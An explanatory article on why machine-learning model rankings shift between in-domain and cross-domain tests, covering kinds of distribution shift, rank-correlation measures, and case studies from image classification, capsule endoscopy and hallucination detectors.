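# Why model rankings change between in-domain and cross-domain tests, and how to report results by type of shift

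## Domains, distribution shifts and model rankings

Researchers compare machine-learning models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of inputs with known correct answers. A team that needs a model often takes the top one on the relevant benchmark and uses it on the team's own data. Those data nearly always differ from the benchmark. For example, the text may come from different users, the pictures from a different camera, or the labels from different annotators. The choice is good only if the benchmark's top model also ranks at or near the top on the new data.

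Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, ask whether the model that ranks highest at classifying swallowable-camera images from one source still ranks highest when the source changes. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, ask the same about language models, for jobs such as summarising clinical notes or triaging support tickets. They found three different models in first place across four subject areas. Language models wrote the questions and graded the answers, so the finding is suggestive at best.

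Torralba and Efros (2011) raised this worry earlier in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, where they compared popular image-recognition datasets and used generalization from one dataset to another as one of their criteria. According to *A Decade’s Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), they found that a classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset an image came from, and that a model trained on one dataset did well on it but failed on others. They also complained that papers made virtually no effort to compare algorithms across datasets.

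### Source, target and the train-by-test matrix

A *domain* is a population of inputs and labels produced by one way of collecting and annotating data. Airline reviews and book reviews, each with star ratings, are two different domains. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) formally define a domain as a joint probability distribution P(X,Y), where X is the input and Y the label. They acknowledge that NLP researchers have no consistent definition and use the word for topic, style, genre or medium.

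The *source* is the domain that a model's training data came from, or the domain on which a team selected the model. The *target* is the domain on which the team then tests or uses it. The definition of source includes the selection domain because outsiders often do not know what data a large language model was trained on, and can then identify only the benchmark they used to choose it.

*In-domain evaluation* tests a model on fresh data from the source. It rests on an assumption that Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, spell out: the training set and the test set share no examples, but both come from the same distribution D. The true error of a model h is the probability that it gets a random example from D wrong,

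R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D.

The error rate on the held-out test set is used to estimate R(h), which cannot be computed directly because D is unknown. A benchmark ranking is therefore an estimate of the models' ranking by R(h) on the source. *Cross-domain evaluation* tests the same models on data from another domain, which replaces D with a different distribution. The definition of R(h) does not guarantee the same ranking under both distributions.

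When several domains each have enough labelled data for training and testing, researchers can fill in a *train-by-test matrix*, with one row for each domain that supplies the training data and one column for each domain that supplies the test data. Here is a made-up case from Calderon and colleagues, for a single kind of model and three domains:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
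|---|---|---|---|
| A | **90** | 75 | 75 |
| B | 95 | **80** | 65 |
| C | 80 | 75 | **70** |

The diagonal cells hold in-domain scores, and all other cells hold cross-domain scores. The model trained on A scores 90 on A and 75 on C (top row). Domain C is hard, since even a model trained on C scores only 70 on it (bottom right). With only the top row, a reader could mistake the drop from 90 to 75 for a failure to transfer.

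Each matrix describes one model, meaning one architecture with one training procedure. To rank models, an evaluator compares the same cell across their matrices. For models trained on source A, cell (A, A) gives the in-domain ranking and cell (A, B) gives the cross-domain ranking for target B. This is easy to confuse with ordering the cells in a single row, which ranks *domains* by how well one model performs on them. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) study that second problem in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, using tweets from 15 American cities and reviews from 15 product categories. An accurate ranking of domains shows a team where its model will perform poorly, but not whether to use another model.

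### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution splits into two factors in either of two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y).

The three elementary kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed. Kimura, Nakamura and Saito (2021) formally define all three in *SHIFT15M*, though they call label shift "target shift" and define concept drift more broadly to include changes in P(X|Y). The definitions below are narrower.

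Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a sentiment classifier is trained on reviews by city customers and tested on reviews from the countryside, where people use different words and write about different things. This is covariate shift as long as any given sentence would get the same label in both places.

Under *label shift*, the class frequencies, P(Y), change while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a clinic's flu detector was built on summer patients and is still used in winter. Patients with flu look the same as they did in summer, and so do patients without it, but a much larger share of patients now have flu.

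*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and labels. For example, if a word is friendly teasing in one region and an insult in another, annotators in the two regions will label the same message differently. An offensive-language filter trained on the first region's labels will make mistakes on the second region's data, even if the messages are identical.

These categories overlap. Covariate shift usually changes the class frequencies too. For example, if rural reviewers write more of the sentences that signal a complaint, negative reviews become more common even though the meaning of each sentence is the same. So a difference in class frequencies between two datasets does not by itself establish label shift. Label shift also usually changes P(Y|X). Suppose 80% of flu patients have a fever and 10% of other patients do. When 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient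 with a fever has flu with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. When 30% have flu and the fever rates are unchanged, the probability is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. It is safest to treat covariate shift and label shift as assumptions about what stays *fixed*, and to consider whether the assumption is plausible for each pair of datasets. Some finer classifications split the inputs into features or the population into subgroups.

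Real dataset pairs rarely fit any of the pure definitions. The SHIFT15M data come from a Japanese fashion website that ran from 2010 to 2020, and one task is to predict how many "likes" an outfit received. Kimura and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which year an image came from and found the task easier the further apart the years were, so the inputs changed over time. The labels changed too, with the mean number of likes rising from 0.94 in 2010 to 37.37 in 2015 while the site was gaining users. The relation between inputs and labels very probably also changed, since an identical outfit posted in 2010 had far fewer users to like it.

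The capsule image datasets that Hanson and Jha use also differ in several ways at once. Kvasir-Capsule comes from a single Norwegian hospital and one capsule system, while Galar comes from two German sites and several systems. The device and the site affect how the images look, the mix of conditions differs, and the line between an erosion and an ulcer can depend on the conventions of the person reading the image. The lists of labels also differ, so Hanson and Jha had to restrict the comparison to eight classes that all their datasets share. When a ranking changes between two such datasets, one cannot tell from their names which difference caused the change.

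### A fall in score and a change in order

Most discussion of distribution shift concerns how far scores fall, which Hanson and Jha explicitly distinguish from whether the ranking changes. If four models score 90, 85, 80 and 75 on the source and 70, 65, 60 and 55 on the target, each loses 20 points, and a careful user might refuse to deploy any of them. But the ranking is unchanged, so the model with the highest source score is still the best of the four on the target. The ranking can also change while the average score stays the same. If two models score 90 and 85 on the source but 85 and 90 on the target, a user who chooses by source score will pick the model that does worse on the target.

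If model A leads model B by *g* points on the source, and A loses *a* points on the target while B loses *b*, then A's lead on the target is *g* − (*a* − *b*). B therefore overtakes A exactly when A's loss exceeds B's by more than *g* points.

Calderon and colleagues report both outcomes. For each of seven language tasks, they compared the best model they had fine-tuned (trained further) on source data with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model given only four worked examples in its prompt. For GPT-3.5, "in-domain" means that the examples came from the same domain as the test question. Each figure is an average over three domains. The first four rows are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the last three measure how similar the generated text is to a reference text.

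| Task | Fine-tuned, in-domain → cross-domain | GPT-3.5, in-domain → cross-domain | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 95.5 → 91.7 | 92.1 → 92.9 | reversed |
| Natural language inference | 91.0 → 89.0 | 72.9 → 71.7 | kept |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 74.4 → 47.2 | 52.7 → 51.9 | reversed |
| Question answering | 83.7 → 83.5 | 60.1 → 59.7 | kept |
| Question generation | 77.7 → 77.5 | 74.6 → 74.5 | kept |
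| Summarization | 63.2 → 62.0 | 64.7 → 64.4 | kept |
| Title generation | 65.1 → 63.2 | 58.5 → 58.4 | kept |

The most striking result is in aspect-based sentiment analysis, the task of identifying which product feature a reviewer mentions and whether the comment is favourable. The fine-tuned model led by 21.7 points in-domain but lost 27.2 cross-domain, while GPT-3.5 lost only 0.8 and moved ahead. In plain sentiment analysis, a much smaller loss reversed the order because the original lead was only 3.4 points. In title generation, the fine-tuned model again lost more than its rival, but its initial lead of 6.6 points was large enough to keep it ahead. These figures are averages over several pairs of domains, so the order may have flipped for individual pairs even in a row marked "kept".

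### Measuring rank agreement

With more than two models, a single number is useful for summarizing how similarly two test sets rank them. The usual choices are Spearman's rho (ρ) and Kendall's tau (τ). Both equal 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and both have an expected value of 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks in place of scores. With n models and no ties it reduces to

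ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's rank on the source and its rank on the target. Because the differences are squared, one model that moves six places counts for much more than six models that move one place each.

Kendall's tau looks at pairs of models. A pair is concordant if both test sets put the same model ahead and discordant if they disagree, and a discordant pair is what the term *ranking reversal* refers to. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

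τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

τ therefore equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that reverse, which makes it the easier of the two to interpret. *RankShift* (2026), a study of document-parsing models, measures that share for each page by counting how many of the 120 pairs formed by its 16 models change order when the scoring protocol changes and the documents stay the same. Among variants of one family of protocols, about 16.7% of pairs reversed, equivalent to a τ of about 0.67. In six of the nine comparisons between two families, 25–36% reversed, equivalent to a τ between 0.50 and 0.28. The domain did not change in these comparisons, so some reordering can come from the scoring method alone.

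A small example shows how the two coefficients work. Four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on the source and 2, 1, 4, 3 on the target. Each has moved by one place, so Σdᵢ² = 4 and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(4 × 15) = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

Of the six pairs, two have reversed (first with second, and third with fourth) and four have not, so

τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33.

The same reordering gives a rho of 0.6 and a tau of 0.33, so a rho from one paper is not comparable with a tau from another.

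The winner has also changed in this example, but you can't tell that from either coefficient. Both give a swap at the top the same weight as a swap at the bottom, and the problem gets worse as the list gets longer. With eleven models, if only the first two trade places, rho is 0.99 and tau is 0.96. If the leader drops to fifth and the next four models each move up one place, rho is still 0.91 and tau is 0.85. Most readers would call that strong agreement, but a team that had picked the leader on the source domain would now be running the fifth-best model.

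A lower-ranked model can also move a long way even when the coefficient is fairly high and the winner is unchanged. Hanson and Jha found a rho of 0.70 between the rankings of eleven models on Kvasir-Capsule and on Galar. Swin-B/384 came first on both, but FocalNet-Base went from eighth on Kvasir-Capsule to second on Galar. By the formula above, a rho of 0.70 with eleven models means that the squared rank differences add up to 66, and FocalNet-Base accounts for 36 of them. A team that tested only its top five models from Kvasir-Capsule on Galar would have missed FocalNet-Base.

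For someone choosing a single model, it helps to know the source winner's target rank and how many points its target score falls below the best one, as well as rho or tau. The gap in points matters because, when the leading models have similar scores, choosing the source winner may lose almost nothing even if another model wins on the target. Sampling error also affects rankings most when scores are close, since a different draw of test examples could reorder the models without any shift.

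## When the in-domain ranking survives a change of dataset

The best evidence that rankings survive a change of dataset comes from image classification, where researchers have tested hundreds or thousands of models on the same pairs of datasets. The two main studies, from 2019 and 2021, mostly cover models trained for one task on one known dataset.

### New test sets and the rising line

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in ten classes. They suspected that years of tuning models against the same test images had inflated the scores. To check, they repeated the original collection process as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave crowdworkers the original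 labelling instructions. They collected 10,000 new ImageNet images, known as ImageNetV2, and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images. They then tested at least 65 existing models on the new ImageNet images and 31 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was close to 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the slope was 1.69. The later models' lead therefore grew on the new images, whereas a lead that came from tuning on the old test images would have shrunk. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in accuracy to slightly harder images.

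On ImageNet, PNASNet dropped from first (82.9%) on the original images to third on the new ones, and NASNet-A rose from fourth (82.5%) to first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images, so a team that had picked PNASNet lost less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the test to targets that differ more from the source in *Accuracy on the Line*. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to deep networks, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. Both axes use the *probit transform*, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transform removes the ceiling at 100%, which would otherwise make the trend curve.

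For most pairs, the models fell near a rising line on this scale, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. In the table, R² is the share of variation in target scores that the line accounts for.

| Source and target | What changes | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.2 | new images, same recipe | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | new images, same recipe | 219 | 0.996 |
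| CIFAR-10 → CINIC-10 | images from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects (object poses) | lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam (wildlife), pretrained models | new camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

When Miller and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model for longer, gave it more data or changed its settings, its results moved along the line. Results on the wildlife photographs fit a line much less well, and models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line there from models trained from scratch.

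### Retraining on a different dataset

Both teams tested source-trained models on the target, comparing cell (A, A) of the train-by-test matrix with cell (A, B). In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) instead compared (A, A) with (B, B) by training each architecture from scratch on a new dataset and testing it there. They asked whether the architectures that won on ImageNet would also have won if the field had spent the 2010s on another benchmark.

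ImageNot is a dataset designed to match ImageNet in size and differ in almost everything else. It has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, and none of the classes appear in ImageNet. The images come from a large web crawl. Software chose them by matching captions to class definitions, and no human checked the labels. A classifier could tell which of the two datasets an image came from 97% of the time.

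Nine architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to recent ones such as ConvNeXt, ranked in the same order on ImageNet and ImageNot. Accuracy was far lower on ImageNot, where the best model reached about 60%, compared with 85% on ImageNet. But relative progress was nearly identical, with EfficientNet V2 scoring about 1.5 times AlexNet's accuracy on each dataset. Salaudeen and Hardt knew what order to expect and could have tuned the models until it appeared, so they set the same tuning budget for all nine in advance.

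This is strong evidence about architectures, and it is useful to a team that plans to train a model on its own data. It is much less useful to a team that wants to deploy an already trained model, because each ImageNot model was trained on data from the distribution it was tested on. The nine architectures are also mostly easy to tell apart, since they are milestones from a decade of rapid progress. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same architectures on CIFAR-10, the order held on average, but the error bars of most of the best models overlapped in some comparisons. They also cite earlier work in which rankings did not replicate cleanly on smaller and older image datasets.

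Rankings on ImageNet seem fairly robust to the choice of metric as well. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on the validity of benchmark scores, reports largely consistent rankings whether the correct label must be the model's first guess or only among its first five. This robustness may not hold for other tasks, since the document-parsing models in *RankShift* changed rank much more often when the scoring protocol changed.

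### How far apart two models must be

A rising line does not guarantee that any particular pair of models keeps its order. Let x be a model's source accuracy on the probit scale, and suppose its target accuracy on the same scale is

y = ax + b + e,

where e is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The error stands for everything about the model that the line does not capture. If one model leads another by a distance D on the source, its expected lead on the target is aD. The two errors are independent, so their difference has standard deviation s√2, and the models swap places with probability

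P(swap) = Φ(−aD / (s√2)).

The constant b has dropped out, which is why a large fall in everyone's score can leave the order alone. With a = 1 and s = 0.1, the formula gives these results for a pair whose weaker model scores 80% on the source:

| Source accuracies | D | Chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 80.0% and 81.4% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 80.0% and 82.7% | 0.10 | 24% |
| 80.0% and 85.1% | 0.20 | 8% |
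| 80.0% and 87.3% | 0.30 | 1.7% |

An in-domain lead of about one and a half points is therefore weak evidence that the same model will lead on the target dataset, though many papers would report it as an improvement. A lead of seven points is very likely to hold there.

The value of s depends on the pair of datasets. If the target scores of the whole pool have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, then s = 0.5 × √(1 − R²), and s = 0.1 corresponds to an R² of 0.96. Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2, which would make s about 0.03, and the closest pair in the table would swap 13% of the time. They found an R² of 0.536 for wildlife models trained from scratch, which would make s about 0.34, and even the pair seven points apart would swap 27% of the time. These figures are rough because the true spread and slope differ between pairs of datasets.

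R² also depends on how many weak models are in the pool. Suppose s = 0.1 and a = 1, and an evaluator drops the weak models, leaving a group whose source scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors then account for half of the variation in target scores, so R² falls from 0.96 to 0.5, although no model has changed. Someone choosing among the top five models should therefore look at the fit for models of that quality, which can be much worse than the published fit.

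The formula probably overstates the risk for closely related models, such as two sizes of one architecture, because their errors are likely to be positively correlated. If the errors have correlation r, the denominator becomes s√(2(1 − r)). The slope matters more than this correlation. With a flat line (a = 0), every pair has a 50% chance of swapping order, and with a negative slope, a larger lead on the source dataset makes a reversal more likely.

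### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found a clear exception in Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides that models sort into tumour and normal. The target slides come from a hospital that supplied no training data, and the hospitals differ in how they stain and image tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on the source data scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at the new hospital, so a good source score is very little help in choosing between models on this pair. The variation remained high after they averaged ten runs of each model, so luck in training doesn't explain most of it. Strong data augmentation, meaning training on altered copies of the images, narrowed the range but did not eliminate it.

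Whether a ranking holds also depends on the kind of corruption. The linear relationship between in-domain and shifted accuracy held when artificial fog was added to CIFAR-10 images (R² of 0.990), but not when Gaussian noise, a random disturbance to each pixel, was added. I would not have guessed this from looking at the images, which suggests that visual similarity is a poor guide to whether a ranking will hold.

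The choice of models can also hide an exception. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which a more diverse selection of models revealed other patterns on some real datasets, including inverse correlations. If all the models in a pool learned in similar ways, their results may fall on a neat line that a differently trained model would not follow.

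Wrong labels in the training data can also turn the correlation negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that they can be enough when combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. Roughly, a flexible model can fit a wrong label only by using incidental details of that example. Relying on those details may reduce accuracy only a little on the source but a lot on a target where they vary differently. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the target error that depends on the label noise and the nuisance features. The ranking held on ImageNot despite its noisy labels, but Salaudeen and Hardt tested each model on the distribution it was trained on, so the incidental details did not shift.

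### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

Shortcuts pull models off the line far less often than many researchers expected. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the source but not reliably in the target. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. Such a model should do well on the source and badly elsewhere. But *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven multi-domain datasets and found that careful ordinary training, which only minimizes the average error on the training data, matched the state of the art throughout.

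Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute accuracy on the line to the benchmarks. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), describes one such condition, which is that the target domain must either reverse the relation between the shortcut and the label or make the shortcut's signal weak enough relative to its noise.

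Photographing other breeds in new pastures and different light would change the cow pictures a great deal without meeting this condition, because the cows would still be standing on grass. Pictures of cows on beaches would come much closer. ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label, is a similar case. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), the baseline algorithms kept high accuracy in domains where the correlation between colour and label was +90% or +80% and did poorly where it was −90%. An evaluator who tested only on the +80% domain would have concluded that relying on colour was harmless.

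Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that in most, models that do better in-domain also tend to do better out-of-domain (accuracy on the line). They infer that most are unsuitable for testing whether models rely on shortcuts. They recommend looking for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally change how shortcuts relate to labels.

This criticism only undermines the claim that shortcuts are rare or harmless in general. The line still describes these datasets correctly, and if a team's target resembles them, the source ranking is a good guide even if the top models use shortcuts. In the audit, a dataset that shows the line fails the conditions, at least if its pool includes models that rely on shortcuts to different degrees. The absence of a line doesn't prove that a dataset meets the conditions, because label noise can also break the line.

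### Subsets on which better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the failures are already present inside the standard benchmarks, where averaging hides them. Their method, OODSelect, trains between 710 and 4,200 models on the source data and records which target examples each model gets right. It then searches for a subset of a given size on which target accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with source accuracy. Because trying every subset is impossible, the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step. They compute the final correlation on models not used in the search.

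The table gives the largest subset they found for each target with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Target | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
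| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in several art styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The most striking result is for chest X-rays, where source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 across all the target images but −0.60 on the selected 77%. A correlation measures the direction of a trend and how closely the models follow it, but not how much accuracy changes, so the −0.60 does not show that better models were much worse on the selected images. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two parts, so for it to rise with source accuracy, accuracy on the other 23% must rise more than three times as fast as it falls on the selected images.

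One objection is that a search for examples with a negative correlation will usually find some. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that random subsets kept the positive correlation and that the most frequently misclassified examples showed almost none, so the method does more than collect hard images. For chest X-rays, the pattern also held when the search and the final test used different families of architectures, though its strength changed. These checks make it unlikely that the result is an accident of particular models, but they do not show that the selected examples form a group that anyone would meet in practice. The X-ray subset differs from the full set in sex, race and some clinical findings, but one of the differences they highlight, in the frequency of a category of pleural conditions, is only 68% against 61%. The AI models they used to describe the subsets in words gave inconsistent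 results.

Differences in labelling could also produce the pattern without any shortcut. If the target's annotators call some borderline X-rays normal and the source's annotators call them abnormal, a model that has learned the source's convention better will make more mistakes on them. Vision-language models provide a partial check because they can classify images without training on the source. Their accuracy on the selected examples rose with their source accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If the labels were simply wrong, better vision-language models should have done worse too. The result still fits either a shortcut or a difference in convention, because these models never learned the source's convention from its training set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against taking the result as proof of robustness, because the models may have seen both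 datasets before, or neither.

In the published NeurIPS abstract, the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of aggregation, which is more cautious than the preprint's "is often". The weaker wording suits the evidence better, because the share varies so much between datasets.

A team whose users closely match the target test set can reasonably argue that a feature that helps on the target as a whole is not a harmful shortcut there. Relying on this argument is riskier if the mix of users may change. Suppose model A trails model B by one point on a group that makes up 77% of patients and leads by five points on everyone else. A is ahead overall by about 0.4 points. If the group grows to 85% of patients, B moves ahead by 0.1 points, although neither model's accuracy has changed within either group.

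## Measured cases of ranking reversal between similar datasets

### Capsule endoscopy

Models ranked in roughly the same order on most of the photograph datasets in the previous section. Hanson and Jha found that rankings were much less stable across medical images that look alike to a non-specialist. They fine-tuned each of 11 backbones (networks already trained on general photographs) on Kvasir-Capsule with the same training settings, then tested them on held-out Kvasir-Capsule videos, Galar, and the test set of the Capsule Vision 2024 challenge (CV2024).

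Hanson and Jha scored the models on the eight shared classes, such as bleeding, ulcer and normal, by keeping each model's probabilities for those classes, rescaling them to add up to 1, and taking the largest as the prediction. They ranked the models by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Going from 11 classes to eight hardly changed the ranking on Kvasir-Capsule, with a rho of 0.955 between the two rankings.

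| Model | Rank on Kvasir-Capsule | Rank on CV2024 | Rank on Galar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B/384 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FocalNet-Base | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 7 | 1 | 9 |

Rho was 0.700 between Kvasir-Capsule and Galar, but only 0.191 between Kvasir-Capsule and CV2024 and 0.264 between CV2024 and Galar. All three figures have wide confidence intervals because only 11 models were compared. Swin-B/384 ranked first on both Kvasir-Capsule and Galar but fifth on CV2024, so a team that chose it for its Kvasir-Capsule score and checked it only on Galar would have missed the drop.

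It would have been hard to predict which target's ranking would agree with the source's. CV2024's test frames come from a hospital in Delhi, although the challenge's training images include Kvasir frames, which makes it sound closer to Kvasir-Capsule. One of Galar's capsule systems is the Olympus system used for Kvasir-Capsule, which may help to explain why their rankings agree, though Hanson and Jha did not test the devices separately.

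Model rankings also vary within Kvasir-Capsule itself. The dataset has two official folds, or groups of videos, and each model trains on one and is tested on the other, then the reverse. The rankings from the two directions had a rho of 0.573, lower than the agreement with Galar. The comparison slightly understates the agreement within Kvasir-Capsule, because the cross-dataset rankings average both directions and are therefore less noisy. But it shows that a rho of 0.7 is about as much agreement as anyone could expect here, and that 0.191 is low even by this standard.

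Hanson and Jha also retrained two of the models, Swin-B/384 and CAFormer-S18, with three random seeds each. Macro F1 varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.006 to 0.012, which is too small to explain the fall in Swin-B/384's average from 0.312 on Kvasir-Capsule to 0.190 on CV2024. Seed variation could still explain swaps between models with similar scores, and Hanson and Jha did not measure it for the other nine backbones.

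### The same capsule models under three metrics

In the second part of the study, Hanson and Jha trained 11 variants of the CAFormer and Swin architectures on a different source dataset, CV2024, and compared their macro F1 on the CV2024 test set and on Galar. Rho between the two sets of results was −0.209. The configuration that ranked first on CV2024 ranked second on Galar, and the one that ranked eighth on CV2024 ranked first.

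They say this reproduces the instability of the first experiment, but the Galar scores are too close to rank most of the models reliably. Eight of the 11 scores are within 0.0102 of each other, about one standard deviation between seeds in the earlier check. The Galar leader beats the CV2024 winner by only 0.016, after trailing it by 0.078 on CV2024. The loss of that 0.078 lead is probably real, but the reversal might disappear with another seed.

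Hanson and Jha also publish two other metrics for these configurations, and these give very different rank agreement. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the predicted classes match the true ones. AUROC, averaged here over the classes, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

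| Metric | Rho, CV2024 with Galar | CV2024 winner's rank on Galar |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | −0.21 | 2 |
| MCC | −0.64 | 10 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.65 | 5 |

The rankings of the same 11 configurations on the same two test sets therefore reverse strongly by MCC but agree fairly well by AUROC. AUROC depends only on how a model orders the frames for each class, while F1 and MCC depend on the class it predicts. Configurations that separated the classes well on CV2024 generally did so on Galar too, but their predictions suited one dataset better than the other.

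One likely reason for the reversal is that six of the eleven configurations were trained with rare classes appearing more often. These six include the four best by MCC on CV2024, but the other five took the top five places on Galar. This would fit a difference in class frequencies between the two test sets. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the six also used staged fine-tuning and the other five did not.

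Hanson and Jha acknowledge that the design is not fully crossed, because they never trained the 11 backbones on CV2024, and that they chose the CV2024 configurations after limited exploration. The first experiment is therefore better evidence of a reversal between similar datasets. The second mainly shows that anyone who claims a reversal needs to specify the metric.

### Hallucination detectors

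A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the text it was given. Many detectors look for hallucinations in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading or writing. The "models" ranked in these comparisons are the detectors.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) compared several hallucination detectors on RAGTruth and SQuAD. The datasets look similar because both include questions that a language model must answer from a short passage. However, RAGTruth also includes summaries and descriptions of businesses, and human annotators labelled its answers. For SQuAD, the paper used another language model to compare each answer with a reference answer.

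They report that no method won consistently. For the language model LLaMA-2 7B, a different detector had the highest AUROC on each of RAGTruth's three tasks, though some of the leads were tiny. Across whole datasets the evidence is thinner, because only four methods have in-domain scores on both:

| Method | RAGTruth, in-domain | SQuAD, in-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.686 |
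| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.658 |

Logistic regression, the simplest method, won on both datasets. ReDeEP fell from second to last, so the two rankings have a rho of 0.4 and a tau of 0.33. For LLaMA-3 8B, the published winner changes from the random forest to logistic regression. But logistic regression's four scores on one dataset are nearly identical to its four scores on the other, which suggests a copying error.

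When Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned the LLaMA-2 7B detectors on all of RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, the detectors failed to transfer: all five AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. Logistic regression dropped from first to third, behind ReDeEP and SAPLMA, a small classifier that uses the model's hidden state as input. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because the rho between the five methods' in-domain and cross-domain scores is still 0.6, and their order on SQuAD means very little when all of them are close to guessing.

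The in-domain scores also overstated detection ability. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, compared with about half of its answers and summaries. A rule that labelled every business description a hallucination and everything else correct scored an AUROC of 0.712, close to ReDeEP's 0.732. The rule is useless on SQuAD, which has no business descriptions.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 hallucination detection methods on six datasets. They argue that four of the six cannot test detectors properly because the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On HaluEval, one of the four, a simple text-similarity score with no access to the model reached an AUROC of 0.98. Their own method, DRIFT, scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

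The model also wrote free-form text in the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench. Human experts labelled RAGTruth, and an automated judge labelled HaluBench. Across the 21 methods with scores on both, rho is −0.29 in the published figures. Three of these methods have doubtful entries. According to the paper's text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the results table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. The third has scores on both datasets, although the paper describes it as unusable on them. Without these three methods, rho is −0.56.

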